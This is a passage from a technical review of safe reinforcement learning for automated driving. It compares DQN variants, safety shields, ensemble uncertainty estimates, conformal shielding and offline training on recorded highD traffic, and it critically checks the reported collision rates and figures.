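| Without mapping | 0% | 37.7% | −83 |
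| Without gated networks | 74.3% | 38.8% | 26 |
| Without reward machine | 98.3% | 87.1% | 70 |

The version in the third row probably drove without a safety check, because the check takes place in the gate, which that version lacks. Its result is therefore weak evidence that the gated networks are essential. A better test of the eleven networks is to compare the last row with the checked DQN with mapping, which uses a single network. The eleven networks were collision-free in 87.1% of episodes and the single network in 87.5%, so the ten extra networks added nothing on this measure. The reward machine added about six points. There is no such breakdown for exiting, where the complete method had its largest lead in finishing the task.

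Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. In the task with forced lane changes, the complete method had no collisions during training, even though it took some actions at random, but it collided in 7.1% of test episodes. The checked DQN took the exit more often when other cars forced lane changes (53.4%) than when they did not (42.3%). The tables don't report the spread between training runs, so differences of ten points may mean little, but the gap between 38.0% and 92.9% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

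The new method also collided in 13.4% of episodes when there were more than two lanes and lane changes were forced, compared with none in ordinary multi-lane traffic. Its average speed fell from 7.34 to 6.69 m/s. These rates count every collision, including any in which another car swerves into the side of the ego vehicle, so many of the collisions might not count against it under the standard of legal safety.

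The study's low speeds limit what it can show about real motorways. The ego vehicle drove at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the surrounding cars started at 5 to 6 m/s. With the study's maximum braking of 6 m/s², a car can stop from 10 m/s in 8.3 m, well within the 50 m that the agent could see, but from 30 m/s it would need 75 m. The agents also had exact vehicle states.

### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

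Most other recent experiments compare an agent with a safety layer to one without. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) did this for several connected vehicles that learn together. Over 100 test episodes, the shielded vehicles never crashed, while the unshielded ones had an average of 6.3 crashes in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic across training runs. The shield had little effect on speed. In light traffic, the shielded vehicles drove at 28.4 m/s and the unshielded ones at 27.7 m/s. In moderate traffic, the speeds were 26.5 m/s with the shield and 27.3 m/s without it.

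In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a safety layer reduced the collision rate in highway-env's highway scene from 11.76% to 0.34% of episodes. These figures are averages over DQN and PPO agents, so they do not show how much the layer reduced collisions for DQN alone.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the same trained DQN with and without a shield, so any difference in driving must come from the shield. However, this comparison does not test whether the network would have driven better if it had trained with the shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, uses the same filter during and after training.

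A safety layer does not always eliminate collisions. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) presents a method that combines cost limits with a shield that predicts a few steps ahead. The method had fewer collisions than those it was compared with, but still had some. The paper gives a collision rate of 0.05 in medium traffic but explains this as 2 collisions in 400 runs, which would be 0.005, so the rate is uncertain. The researchers suggest tuning the cost limits and the number of predicted steps automatically.

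Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026) directly compared penalties with an external check in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*. In their SUMO simulation, a car in a lane of mixed traffic has to join the back of a platoon, a group of automated cars that travel close together in their own lane. Every half second, the car either changes lane or picks one of five accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s². They trained a DQN, a double DQN (which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values) and PPO.

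When the reward included penalties for risky behaviour, PPO did best. It joined the platoon in about 98% of attempts and collided in fewer than 1%, but needed more decisions to complete the manoeuvre. An external controller based on time to collision prevented collisions effectively, but Yin and colleagues found that its interventions could make joining less efficient, and some attempts to join failed as a result.

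## Tests with unfamiliar traffic and imperfect sensing

Most of the experiments so far tested a network in the kind of traffic it had trained on and gave it the exact positions of the other cars. Even the forced lane changes in Yan and colleagues' comparison were part of the agents' training. On a real road, a car will meet situations that its training left out, and its sensors will sometimes be wrong. These problems need different remedies because a program can recognise an input unlike its training data, but if a false input looks ordinary, the program can't detect the error from that input alone.

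### Why a Q-network gives no warning

Training fits a Q-network to the situations in the replay buffer. Its scores for other situations are extrapolated and may be wrong. The score alone doesn't indicate whether the buffer held 10,000 similar situations or none. Choosing the manoeuvre with the highest score makes this worse, because the car will pick a dangerous manoeuvre if an error raises its score above the others.

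In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained a DQN to drive a 16-metre lorry with a trailer on a simulated one-way highway, where the other vehicles had target speeds of 15 to 35 m/s. They then placed a stationary vehicle 300 m ahead, with slower cars blocking the next lane. The DQN braked too late to avoid a collision.

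### Ten networks instead of one

The remedy in the same study is an ensemble of ten networks. Each one computes its Q-values as a sum:

Q_k(s, a) = f(s, a; θ_k) + β · p(s, a; θ̂_k)

Here f is a trainable network, p is a network with the same architecture whose random initial weights stay fixed, and β scales p's output. Each of the ten ensemble members has its own p and its own replay buffer, and each new experience enters each buffer with probability 0.5. One randomly chosen member selects all the actions in a training episode, which replaces ε-greedy exploration.

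The fixed random part, p, called a "randomised prior function", is meant to make the networks disagree in unfamiliar situations. Training adjusts f to cancel out p where there are data, so the ten sums converge there, but they stay apart elsewhere because nothing cancels the random parts. Without p, ten networks with similar training data might all extrapolate in the same way and give the same wrong answer.

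The measure of disagreement is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the Q-values divided by their mean. If three networks score a manoeuvre at 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1, the coefficient is 0.008. If they score it at 8, 10 and 12, the mean is the same but the coefficient is 0.16. After training, the car takes the manoeuvre with the highest mean score among those whose coefficient is below a threshold. If no manoeuvre qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

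In familiar traffic, the coefficient for the chosen manoeuvres settled at about 0.01, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. One weakness of the coefficient is that it becomes very large when the mean score is close to zero, even if the networks differ little.

### Inside and outside the training traffic

In familiar traffic, both the ensemble and the DQN learned to complete all 100 test episodes without a collision, though the DQN had occasional collisions later in training. The ensemble earned slightly more reward, and its results varied less between training runs.

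The difference was much clearer in unfamiliar traffic. With the stationary vehicle ahead, the ensemble also gave its highest mean score to maintaining speed, so averaging ten networks had not corrected the error. But the coefficient rose above the threshold as soon as the vehicle came within sensor range, at 200 m, and the lorry braked hard. At that braking rate, it needs only 78 m to stop from 25 m/s.

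In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane while a slow vehicle blocked the lorry's own lane. The DQN moved left and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave its highest scores to moving left, but the coefficient for doing so was above 0.025, compared with about 0.015 for staying in lane and braking gently. The lorry therefore braked gently, let the car pass and then changed lane. The margin was small, and a threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the unsafe lane change. Oncoming vehicles were easier to detect, with coefficients above 0.2.

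Those were single demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) tested the same method over many episodes at junctions. They trained it with crossing cars that had target speeds of 8 to 12 m/s. The coefficient settled at around 0.04, with 99% of values below 0.15, so they set the threshold at 0.2.

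In familiar traffic, the trained ensemble still collided occasionally without the threshold but had no collisions in 100 test episodes with it. That result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The coefficient rose sharply before one of the collisions that the threshold prevented, so the method can also detect situations that are merely rare in training. When the researchers raised the speed of the crossing cars to as high as 20 m/s, the threshold prevented most but not all collisions.

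The car also used its fallback in more episodes as the traffic got faster, as it should. In familiar traffic, however, a fallback is mostly a nuisance. The car makes four decisions a second, so if no manoeuvre qualified in one decision out of 1,000, it would brake for no visible reason about every four minutes.

### Risk that more training cannot remove

Disagreement between networks indicates a lack of experience rather than ordinary risk. Suppose a car emerges from behind a building in one crossing out of ten. With enough data, all ten networks will agree on the average result of driving straight across, so the coefficient will be low even though the manoeuvre is dangerous. Researchers call this randomness in outcomes aleatoric uncertainty. Unlike epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience, it cannot be reduced by collecting more data.

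Distributional Q-learning measures the randomness by estimating the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) uses a version in which the network takes an extra input τ between 0 and 1 and outputs the return that the car will fall below with probability τ.

For example, suppose crossing now earns 10 with probability 95% and −10, for a crash, with probability 5%. The average is 9.0. If waiting earns 8.5 for certain, an ordinary Q-network crosses. A risk-averse agent can instead compare the averages of the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk:

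CVaR_α = average return over the worst share α of outcomes

With α = 0.5, the worst half of the crossings contains all the crashes, which make up a tenth of that half. The average is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10 = 8.0, so the agent waits.

The full method, EQN, trains ten such networks with random priors. The variance of returns, averaged over the networks, measures randomness in traffic, while the variance between the networks' average returns measures lack of experience. Each variance has its own threshold. Because the thresholds apply to the variance rather than the coefficient of variation, the right settings depend on the size of the rewards.

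### Hidden vehicles and unknown intentions

The 2021 study tested these agents at junctions where obstacles hide the approaching cars. The agent drives a 12-metre lorry, which starts 200 m away at 15 m/s, and chooses once a second between stop, cruise and go. It receives a reward of 10 for crossing and a penalty of 10 for a collision or for coming too close to another vehicle. The crossing cars do not react to the lorry, so collisions are more frequent than they would be with normal drivers.

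In sparse traffic, the DQN drove through at full speed whenever it saw no car. It collided in 10.7% of episodes and took 15.9 seconds on average. A distributional agent trained on the worst half of outcomes slowed down near the hidden area. It collided in 0.1% of episodes but took an average of 24.0 seconds.

The DQN crossed fast because doing so had a higher expected discounted reward, even with the risk of a crash included. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, arriving eight seconds later reduces the value of the reward for crossing by about a third. Crossing slowly is therefore worth about 0.66 of the full reward, while crossing fast with an 11% risk of a crash is worth roughly 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78.

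In dense traffic, each agent drove 1,000 test episodes for each of five training runs:

| Agent | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Distributional, average return | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Distributional, worst half of outcomes | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Distributional, worst tenth of outcomes | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Distributional, randomness threshold 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
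| Distributional, randomness threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| EQN, no threshold | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, randomness threshold 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, the same plus an experience threshold of 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Removing the last few collisions makes crossings much slower if the agent relies on the randomness threshold alone. EQN needed 71.1 seconds per crossing to avoid all collisions with that threshold. With the experience threshold as well, it needed 48.9 seconds, presumably because some of the remaining collisions happened in situations that were rare in training.

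Part of the randomness comes from other drivers' intentions. In one episode, a car approaching the junction had slowed down behind another that was turning off. Most cars that slow down there are about to turn off too, so the average return was high if the lorry went. The estimated distribution of returns also included a small chance of a collision, and its variance was 12.0. The lorry would have waited under any variance threshold below that.

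A designer can adjust the thresholds after training, but must retrain the agent for every new value of α. Hoel and colleagues show this with a small decision problem. An agent retrained to be risk-averse always gets a return of 1. An agent that trains on the average return and switches to the risk-averse measure afterwards gets 0, because its estimates are based on continuing to take risks. The same kind of error occurs in the fork example, where the values were based on exits that the filter would block.

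To test lack of experience separately, the researchers started the lorry close to the junction, where the obstacles no longer hid the crossing traffic, and raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 to 25 m/s. Without a threshold, collisions increased significantly. A strict threshold kept them near zero, but more episodes ran out of time. The method worked only with enough networks and enough weight on the random priors. Both settings made little difference in familiar traffic, so tuning them on ordinary test results could produce an ensemble that gives no useful warning.

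The fallback stops the lorry only if it still has room to stop before the junction. Otherwise it follows the network's recommendation, because stopping in the middle of the junction could itself cause a collision. A warning that comes too late therefore has no effect. Training EQN took 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 12 for the DQN.

### Scoring risk and reward separately

Schmidt and colleagues take another approach to risk in SafeDQN, which weighs separate estimates of reward and crash cost. They tested it in six SUMO scenarios, alongside DQN and PPO agents that had only a fixed penalty for crashes. They varied the training traffic by making a car ahead brake hard every three seconds and others change speed at random. In early experiments, this had made the agents noticeably safer.

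The table gives the average return, with the crash rate in brackets. The car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a small reward for speed at every step.

| Scenario | DQN | PPO | SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 78 (0%) | 141 (8%) | 150 (0%) |
| Right turn | 74 (30%) | 111 (10%) | 156 (0%) |
| Roundabout | 42 (4%) | 118 (18%) | 44 (0%) |
| Highway, driving | 14 (20%) | 144 (20%) | 107 (18%) |
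| Highway, merging | 4 (0%) | 45 (2%) | 5 (0%) |
| Highway, splitting | 40 (0%) | 148 (6%) | 132 (0%) |

SafeDQN did very well on the two turns. In the merging scenario it had no crashes, but its return of 5 means the car completed at most about half of its trips, and perhaps hardly any. On the open highway it still crashed in 18% of episodes. The zero crash rates also make SafeDQN look somewhat safer than it is, because from each run the researchers picked the version with the highest return among those with the fewest crashes.

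One advantage of a separate risk estimate is that a designer can check it. Of the actions that led directly to a crash, the network had marked 93% to 96% as high-risk in the city scenarios and 81% to 87% on the highways. In the highway driving scenario, however, only 21% of the actions marked as high-risk led directly to a crash, so a filter based on those marks would often intervene unnecessarily. These figures come from the replay buffer, so they describe familiar traffic.

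Schmidt and colleagues also noticed that both estimates were rather sensitive to small changes in the input. This sensitivity can be reasonable, since a small difference in position sometimes determines whether two cars collide, but it also means a small measurement error can change the decision.

### A five-metre error

A safety rule can be just as sensitive. In the earlier lane-change example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and a car behind it in the target lane travels at 35 m/s. That car must be at least 55.3 m away when the two-second manoeuvre ends, so it must be at least 65.3 m away when the manoeuvre begins.

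Suppose the sensor reports a gap of 68 m, and the check permits the lane change. If the sensor has overestimated the gap by 5 m, the true gap is 63 m, at which the same rule forbids the lane change. By the end of the manoeuvre, the gap will be 53 m. If the ego vehicle then had to brake fully, the other car, with its one-second reaction time, would hit it at about 6 m/s.

The proof behind the rule is still correct, but it assumed a known limit on measurement error, and the check included no margin for that error. An ensemble would not help here, because a 68 m gap is ordinary and all ten networks would give similar value estimates.

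The designer can allow for the error by requiring a reading of at least 70.3 m, but the check then rejects some safe lane changes. If the sensor is exact, the check rejects every gap between 65.3 and 70.3 m. If the sensor reads 5 m short, the check rejects safe gaps of up to 75.3 m.

### Conformal shields

The remaining question is how large an error to allow for. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that answers it from data. For the gap sensor, it would work as follows:

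1. Collect cases in which both the sensor's reading and the true gap are known, and which played no part in training the perception system.
2. Sort the n errors by size.
3. For a coverage of 95%, take the error at rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 95th smallest.
4. From then on, treat every gap within that distance of the reading as possible.

If the 95th smallest error is 5 m, a reading of 68 m becomes a range from 63 to 73 m. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such ranges, or sets of possible states, with a shield. The method first computes a shield that assumes perfect perception. At run time, it permits an action only if that shield permits it in every state in the set. In the example, the rule forbids the lane change at 63 m, so the conformal shield blocks it.

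The coverage guarantee is

P(the true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the designer accepts. It holds for any perception network, however poor, because a poor one simply produces larger sets. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case could swap places without changing the probabilities. Calibrating in dry weather and driving in fog would break it.

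Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weaker than it may look. At 95% coverage and one decision a second, the set misses the true state about three times a minute on average, though most misses will be harmless. With four neighbouring cars and a separate 95% range for each, the chance that all four are right could be as low as 80%. The coverage is also an average over all situations, so if dense traffic makes up a tenth of the data, coverage could be 59% there and 99% on open roads.

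Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove the stronger claim that each permitted action is safe with probability 1 − α. That would require calibration data from the states the shielded system visits, but the shield changes which states those are. They suggest recalibrating repeatedly with the shield on, and leave the proof for future work. They do prove a limit on total risk for systems with perfect perception. If the shield allows each decision a risk of at most λ and always leaves some action available, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this limit is 96%, so it offers little assurance.

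The shield was tested on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft on a taxiway, not on a car. A camera network sorted the robot's position and heading into 15 states. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% and 99.5% reduced failures, but it also enlarged the sets of possible states, so the robot more often got stuck because no action was safe in every state in the set. At 95% coverage, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that treated the camera network's output as correct, but at the higher settings it did so less often.

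Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that exchangeability can fail just because the driving policy changes, since the system then visits different states. They instead estimate how often the perception system produces each output in each true state, which a new policy does not change. Because the data are limited, they use a range for each rate.

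Their small numerical example can stand for a lane change. Suppose the car starts with a probability of 40% to 60% that the gap is long enough. The sensor reports "long enough" in 70% to 90% of cases when this is true and in 20% to 40% when it is false. After such a report, the lowest probability consistent with these ranges is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

and the highest is 87%. A shield that requires at least 60% has to use the lower figure, so it blocks the lane change. This guarantee also depends on the true rates staying within their ranges, which fog could upset. The full calculation was too slow for the largest test problems. A faster version based on sampling could handle them, but it lacks the proof.

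### Driving tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent driving tests confirm that uncertainty predicts failure, but also that reacting to every warning would cause many unnecessary stops. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) measures uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network and recording how much its output changes. Across 113,000 simulated drives, the failure rate rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. Failures included collisions, leaving the road and not finishing. The relationship is strong, but 85% of the most uncertain drives still ended without failure, so a car that stopped in all of them would usually have done so unnecessarily. It would also still have failed in about 1% of the least uncertain drives.

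*Centaur* (2025) found the same problem with a network that plans the car's whole path. Its best uncertainty measure detected 62.8% of failures. Switching to a cautious fallback path after a warning lowered the overall driving score with every measure tested, and the drop was larger for measures that detected more failures. Using the warning to adjust the network immediately gave better results.

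A gentler response is to make the safety check stricter as uncertainty rises. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Like EQN, it uses an ensemble with random priors that estimates the distribution of returns, and it trains on the worst quarter of outcomes. It outputs steering and acceleration, so it is not a DQN. A filter changes each action only as much as needed to keep the car away from other vehicles.

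The researchers tested the method on left turns in traffic 50% denser than in the standard test. A run counts as a violation if it ends in a collision or a broken traffic rule, and as frozen if the car stops making progress.

| Method | Reached goal | Violation | Frozen | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method (SAC) | 61.3% | 35.3% | 3.3% | 8.7 m/s |
| Switch to a recovery policy at a fixed threshold | 36.9% | 15.8% | 47.3% | 5.4 m/s |
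| Best earlier safety layer | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.9% | 8.4 m/s |
| Filter adjusted to uncertainty | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 6.7 m/s |

The fixed threshold left the car frozen in almost half of its runs. The adjustable filter had half as many violations and far fewer frozen runs, and it drove 23% slower than the agent with no safety method. In the standard test, its violation rate was 4.5%.

The filter is stricter than normal only in roughly the most uncertain 5% of decisions. It is looser in the rest, which helps the car keep moving. But a loosened limit no longer guarantees that the car stays in the safe region, and low uncertainty does not prove that the chosen action is right. The denser traffic was also only moderately unfamiliar, because the other cars followed the same driver model as in training.

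## Recorded traffic, test vehicles and road use

Recorded traffic replaces the simulator's driver model with the behaviour of real drivers. A Q-network can learn from recordings because Q-learning is off-policy. But the recordings contain only the manoeuvres those drivers chose, and the other cars don't respond to the network's actions.

### A constrained DQN trained on highD

Kalweit and colleagues, who compared four agents in SUMO, also trained their constrained DQN on highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. They mistakenly give the length of the recordings as 147 hours. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports 16.5 hours of video, in which 110,000 vehicles drove 45,000 km in a combined 447 hours. V7 Labs' dataset description, *highD*, gives the driving time as 147 hours, which is implausible because the vehicles would then have averaged 306 km/h.

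Kalweit and colleagues built their training data from the five seconds before and after each lane change, sampled every two seconds. Each lane change gave five samples, and so four transitions. The replay buffer held about 20,000 transitions from 5,000 lane changes, or roughly 11 hours of driving. Their simulated batch of 500,000 transitions covered about 278 hours.

Lane changes make up a quarter of the transitions in this buffer, whereas drivers in highD changed lane only about once every 2.4 minutes, or in one of every 73 two-second decisions. The network needs many examples of lane changes, so the selection is reasonable, but it leaves out every driver who stayed in lane, including any who wanted to overtake and never found a gap.

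When tested in SUMO with 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, the agent trained on highD performed as well as the one trained in the simulator. With 50 or more, the difference between them grew, presumably in favour of the simulator-trained agent, which had trained among the same kind of cars. The highD agent also outperformed the filtered DQN, but this was easy to do because the filtered DQN never changed lane.

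Traffic density may explain why the difference grew at that point. On the three-lane, 1,000-metre loop, 50 vehicles have an average of 60 m of lane each. The highD totals imply about 27 vehicles in view at a time on 420 m of road with four to six lanes, or 62 to 93 m of lane each. The difference grew roughly where the simulated traffic became denser than the average recording. Kalweit and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and some periods in the recordings were busier than the average.

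### Why rare actions look too good

A Q-network scores every manoeuvre in every situation, including manoeuvres that no recorded driver chose. Suppose thousands of drivers kept their lane in some situation, and the network correctly scores this at 8. Nobody moved left because the gap was too small, and the true value of moving left is 3. The network has to extrapolate its score for moving left from other situations.

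A guess of 2 does no harm because the maximum is still 8, but a guess of 9 becomes the maximum and raises the scores of the actions that led there. In a simulator, the car would soon move left and get a poor result, which would lower the score. With a fixed recording, the car never tries the move, so the guess is not corrected.

The constrained Q-update removes this error for forbidden moves, but not for permitted ones that people rarely make, such as moving into the lane behind a slow lorry.

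Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a common remedy. For each recorded state s and action a_rec, it adds a term to the loss:

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ]

The sum covers all actions, and α sets the weight of the term. Suppose the scores are 8 for keeping the lane, 9 for moving left and 7 for moving right, and the recorded driver kept the lane. The bracket equals 9.41 − 8 = 1.41. To reduce it, training lowers the score for moving left with a strength of 0.67 and the score for moving right with 0.09, and raises the score for keeping the lane with 0.76. The unrecorded action with the highest score therefore falls fastest. The method penalises an action for being rare, whether or not it is bad, so it can lower the score of an emergency swerve that would have been the right choice.

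In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained a CQL agent on about 200,000 nine-second scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In simulations of 1,000 unseen scenes, the agent succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%. The best imitation agent, which used the same network architecture but copied the recorded driver, succeeded in 17.3% and collided in 31.1%. Small errors took the imitation agent into situations outside its training data, where it made larger errors.

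The comparison favours learning values over copying actions, but it does not show how much the conservative term contributed, because Guillen-Perez did not test Q-learning without it. In about 41% of scenes, the CQL agent neither succeeded nor collided. Both agents received ten points along the recorded driver's future route, which made the task easier. The agents output steering and acceleration, so these results do not apply directly to choosing manoeuvres.

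### Missing crashes and hidden reasons

Most drivers avoid dangerous choices, so recordings of ordinary traffic contain few of them. If drivers crashed once per million kilometres, the 45,000 km of driving in the highD dataset would have only about a 4% chance of including a crash.

HighD contains critical manoeuvres, mainly tailgating and risky lane changes, according to Krajewski and colleagues. A learner rewarded for speed can score these manoeuvres highly. If a tight lane change causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts, a recording with 100 of them will probably show only the gain in speed. CQL doesn't correct for this, because it raises the scores of recorded actions, so the missing information about danger has to come from the safety rule.

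The recordings also leave out some driving conditions, because the drone flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. It filmed 420 m of road, and the median vehicle was in view for 13.6 seconds, long enough for about seven decisions at one every two seconds. Things outside the frame could still affect how people drove.

*Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset* (2025) studied 10,127 lane changes at the site that supplied 37 of the 60 recordings. Wang and Gao compared drivers' speed just before a lane change with their average speed in the five seconds after it. In one direction, drivers gained 0.50 m/s on average, and in the other they lost 0.39 m/s. Wang and Gao suspect that there was an on-ramp before the filmed section on one side and an exit after it on the other. When they left out lane changes towards the suspected exit, the average speed loss was no longer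 significant.

If they are right, some drivers slowed down because they were leaving the motorway. A Q-network rewarded for speed would attribute the slowdown to the lane change and learn to avoid similar moves. Its reward could not account for reaching the exit, because the exit is not in the recording.

### Recorded cars that cannot react

A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does. Suppose a driver in the recording waits behind a lorry while another car passes on the left at constant speed. If the learner moves left instead, the replayed car runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also make driving look too easy. If the recorded driver cut in and the car behind braked, that car will brake and open a gap in every replay, even if the learner stays in its lane.

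Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, measure how far a new plan departs from the recorded interaction. They start with the probability, according to the data, of the recorded ego path together with the other cars' recorded movements. They divide it by the probability of the new ego path together with those same movements. The logarithm of this ratio splits into two parts:

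log [ p(old path) / p(new path) ] + log [ p(others' movements | old path) / p(others' movements | new path) ]

Suppose that, in the same starting situation, 70% of drivers wait and 30% move left. The car behind holds its speed 95% of the time when the driver waits, but only 10% of the time when the driver moves left. In the recording, the driver waited and the car behind held its speed. For a learner that moves left, the first part is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and the second is log(0.95/0.10) = 2.25. Moving left is only 2.3 times rarer than waiting, but moving left while the car behind holds its speed is 22 times rarer than the recorded combination. Most offline methods limit only the first part, so they would allow this move.

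Selim and colleagues estimate the second part with two classifiers trained to distinguish recorded ego paths from newly generated ones. Only one classifier also receives the other cars' movements, so the difference between their outputs isolates the interaction. Training penalizes a plan if its interaction part exceeds a tolerance.

The method was tested on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from recorded drives. The other cars either followed their recorded paths or were simulated so that they reacted to the car being tested. Higher scores are better.

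| Training method | Hard scenes, replayed cars | Hard scenes, reacting cars | Random scenes, replayed cars | Random scenes, reacting cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 78.4 | 68.2 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 70.1 | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| The same, with the interaction penalty | 78.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 86.3 |

Every method scored lower when the other cars reacted. In the hard scenes, the penalty made no real difference with replayed cars but added 2.8 points with reacting ones, so a test using only replay would have missed the benefit. The scores are averages over ten stages of training and typically varied by one or two points between stages, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The method scores whole trajectories rather than manoeuvres.

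Another remedy is to learn a driver model from recordings and train the DQN among simulated cars that use it. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) does this in highway-env with a DQN that chooses between five actions. As its title suggests, the model that best imitates people need not be the best one to train with. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) combines a DQN variant that makes lane-change decisions every two seconds with a second learner that controls the car every 0.1 seconds. Both learners use models of human driving learned from recordings of 2,325 vehicles near Cologne, of which about 370 (15.8%) changed lane. The learners themselves still train in SUMO.

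### Tests on physical vehicles

Physical tests of a DQN that chooses manoeuvres appear to be rare. Most published tests of reinforcement learning on real vehicles use other kinds of learner, and the reports tend to describe successful manoeuvres without giving the distance driven or the intervention rate.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, demonstrated their method on an experimental vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. The method aims to ensure that further training never makes the car drive worse, and they report that the car matched or outperformed its default driving policy at every stage. It builds on *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in which a rule-based policy normally drives. The learned policy intervenes only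 when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. With a shield, the learned policy normally drives and the rules intervene. Good road results from either design reflect the combined system, so they don't show how well the learned policy would drive alone.

In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a car learned on a real route, using an actor-critic method rather than a DQN, while a person took over when necessary. During the first 10,000 steps the car behaved almost at random, and the person intervened often. By 80,000 steps it could complete the route without intervention. It also drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle and handled a busy junction. The person in effect performed action replacement, which made trial and error possible outside a simulator.

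Selim and colleagues ran their policy on a full-size autonomous truck, the largest vehicle used, on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed other vehicles, responded to a vehicle overtaking it and drove through curves. The researchers describe the results as qualitative evidence that the method can work with real sensors and vehicle dynamics.

*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) tested its learned policy with small robot vehicles, one of them driven by a person. The policy overtook a slow vehicle by changing to the right lane. At a junction without traffic lights, it went first if the other vehicle slowed down and otherwise waited. A motion-capture system measured the vehicles' positions 200 times a second, so the test avoided most of the sensing errors a car would have on the road.

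*A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses adjustable safety limits so that an overly conservative safety check does not stop the policy from improving. It reports safe and reasonable actions in simulation and on a real vehicle.

These tests show that learned policies can run on physical vehicles, but short demonstrations cannot establish a low crash rate. By the 3/n rule used earlier for simulated trials, a vehicle that drives 100 km without a collision could still have a true rate as high as one collision every 33 km.

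### Evidence for use on public roads

Commercial driverless fleets drive much farther than test vehicles, but their crash rates are relevant to the methods described here only if the operator has disclosed that a Q-network selects the manoeuvres. Even then, the crash rate reflects the whole system, including its sensors, trajectory planner and emergency functions, so it cannot show how much the network or its safety check contributed.

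Manufacturers also have to deal with two kinds of hazard. The international standard ISO 26262 covers those caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a processor that returns a wrong result. ISO 21448 covers those that arise without a fault, because a function is not good enough for the situation. If a Q-network overestimates the value of entering a small gap, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, since every component may be working as built.

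A runtime check can help with such hazards because it gives the manufacturer a precise claim to test, namely that the car never carries out a manoeuvre that breaks a stated rule. The check is a short program, so engineers can examine it and its assumptions much more easily than a network's weights. But the check itself then becomes safety-critical, so the manufacturer has to guard against faults in its software and hardware. The check also cannot protect the car from a vehicle that the sensors missed.

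The claim depends on a model of how the car and the surrounding traffic can move. Krasowski and colleagues allow this model to be much simpler than reality if it is "conformant", meaning that it covers all safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. It must account for random disturbances and anything the designer does not know. They conclude that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. If the designer cannot put firm limits on measurement errors or disturbances, they recommend probabilistic methods, which may occasionally let an unsafe action through.

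Replayed cars cannot react, but that does not matter when testing such a model against recorded movements, as suggested earlier for reachable sets. However, highD contains only daytime traffic in good weather, so the model's limits on braking and steering might not hold in rain or on ice.
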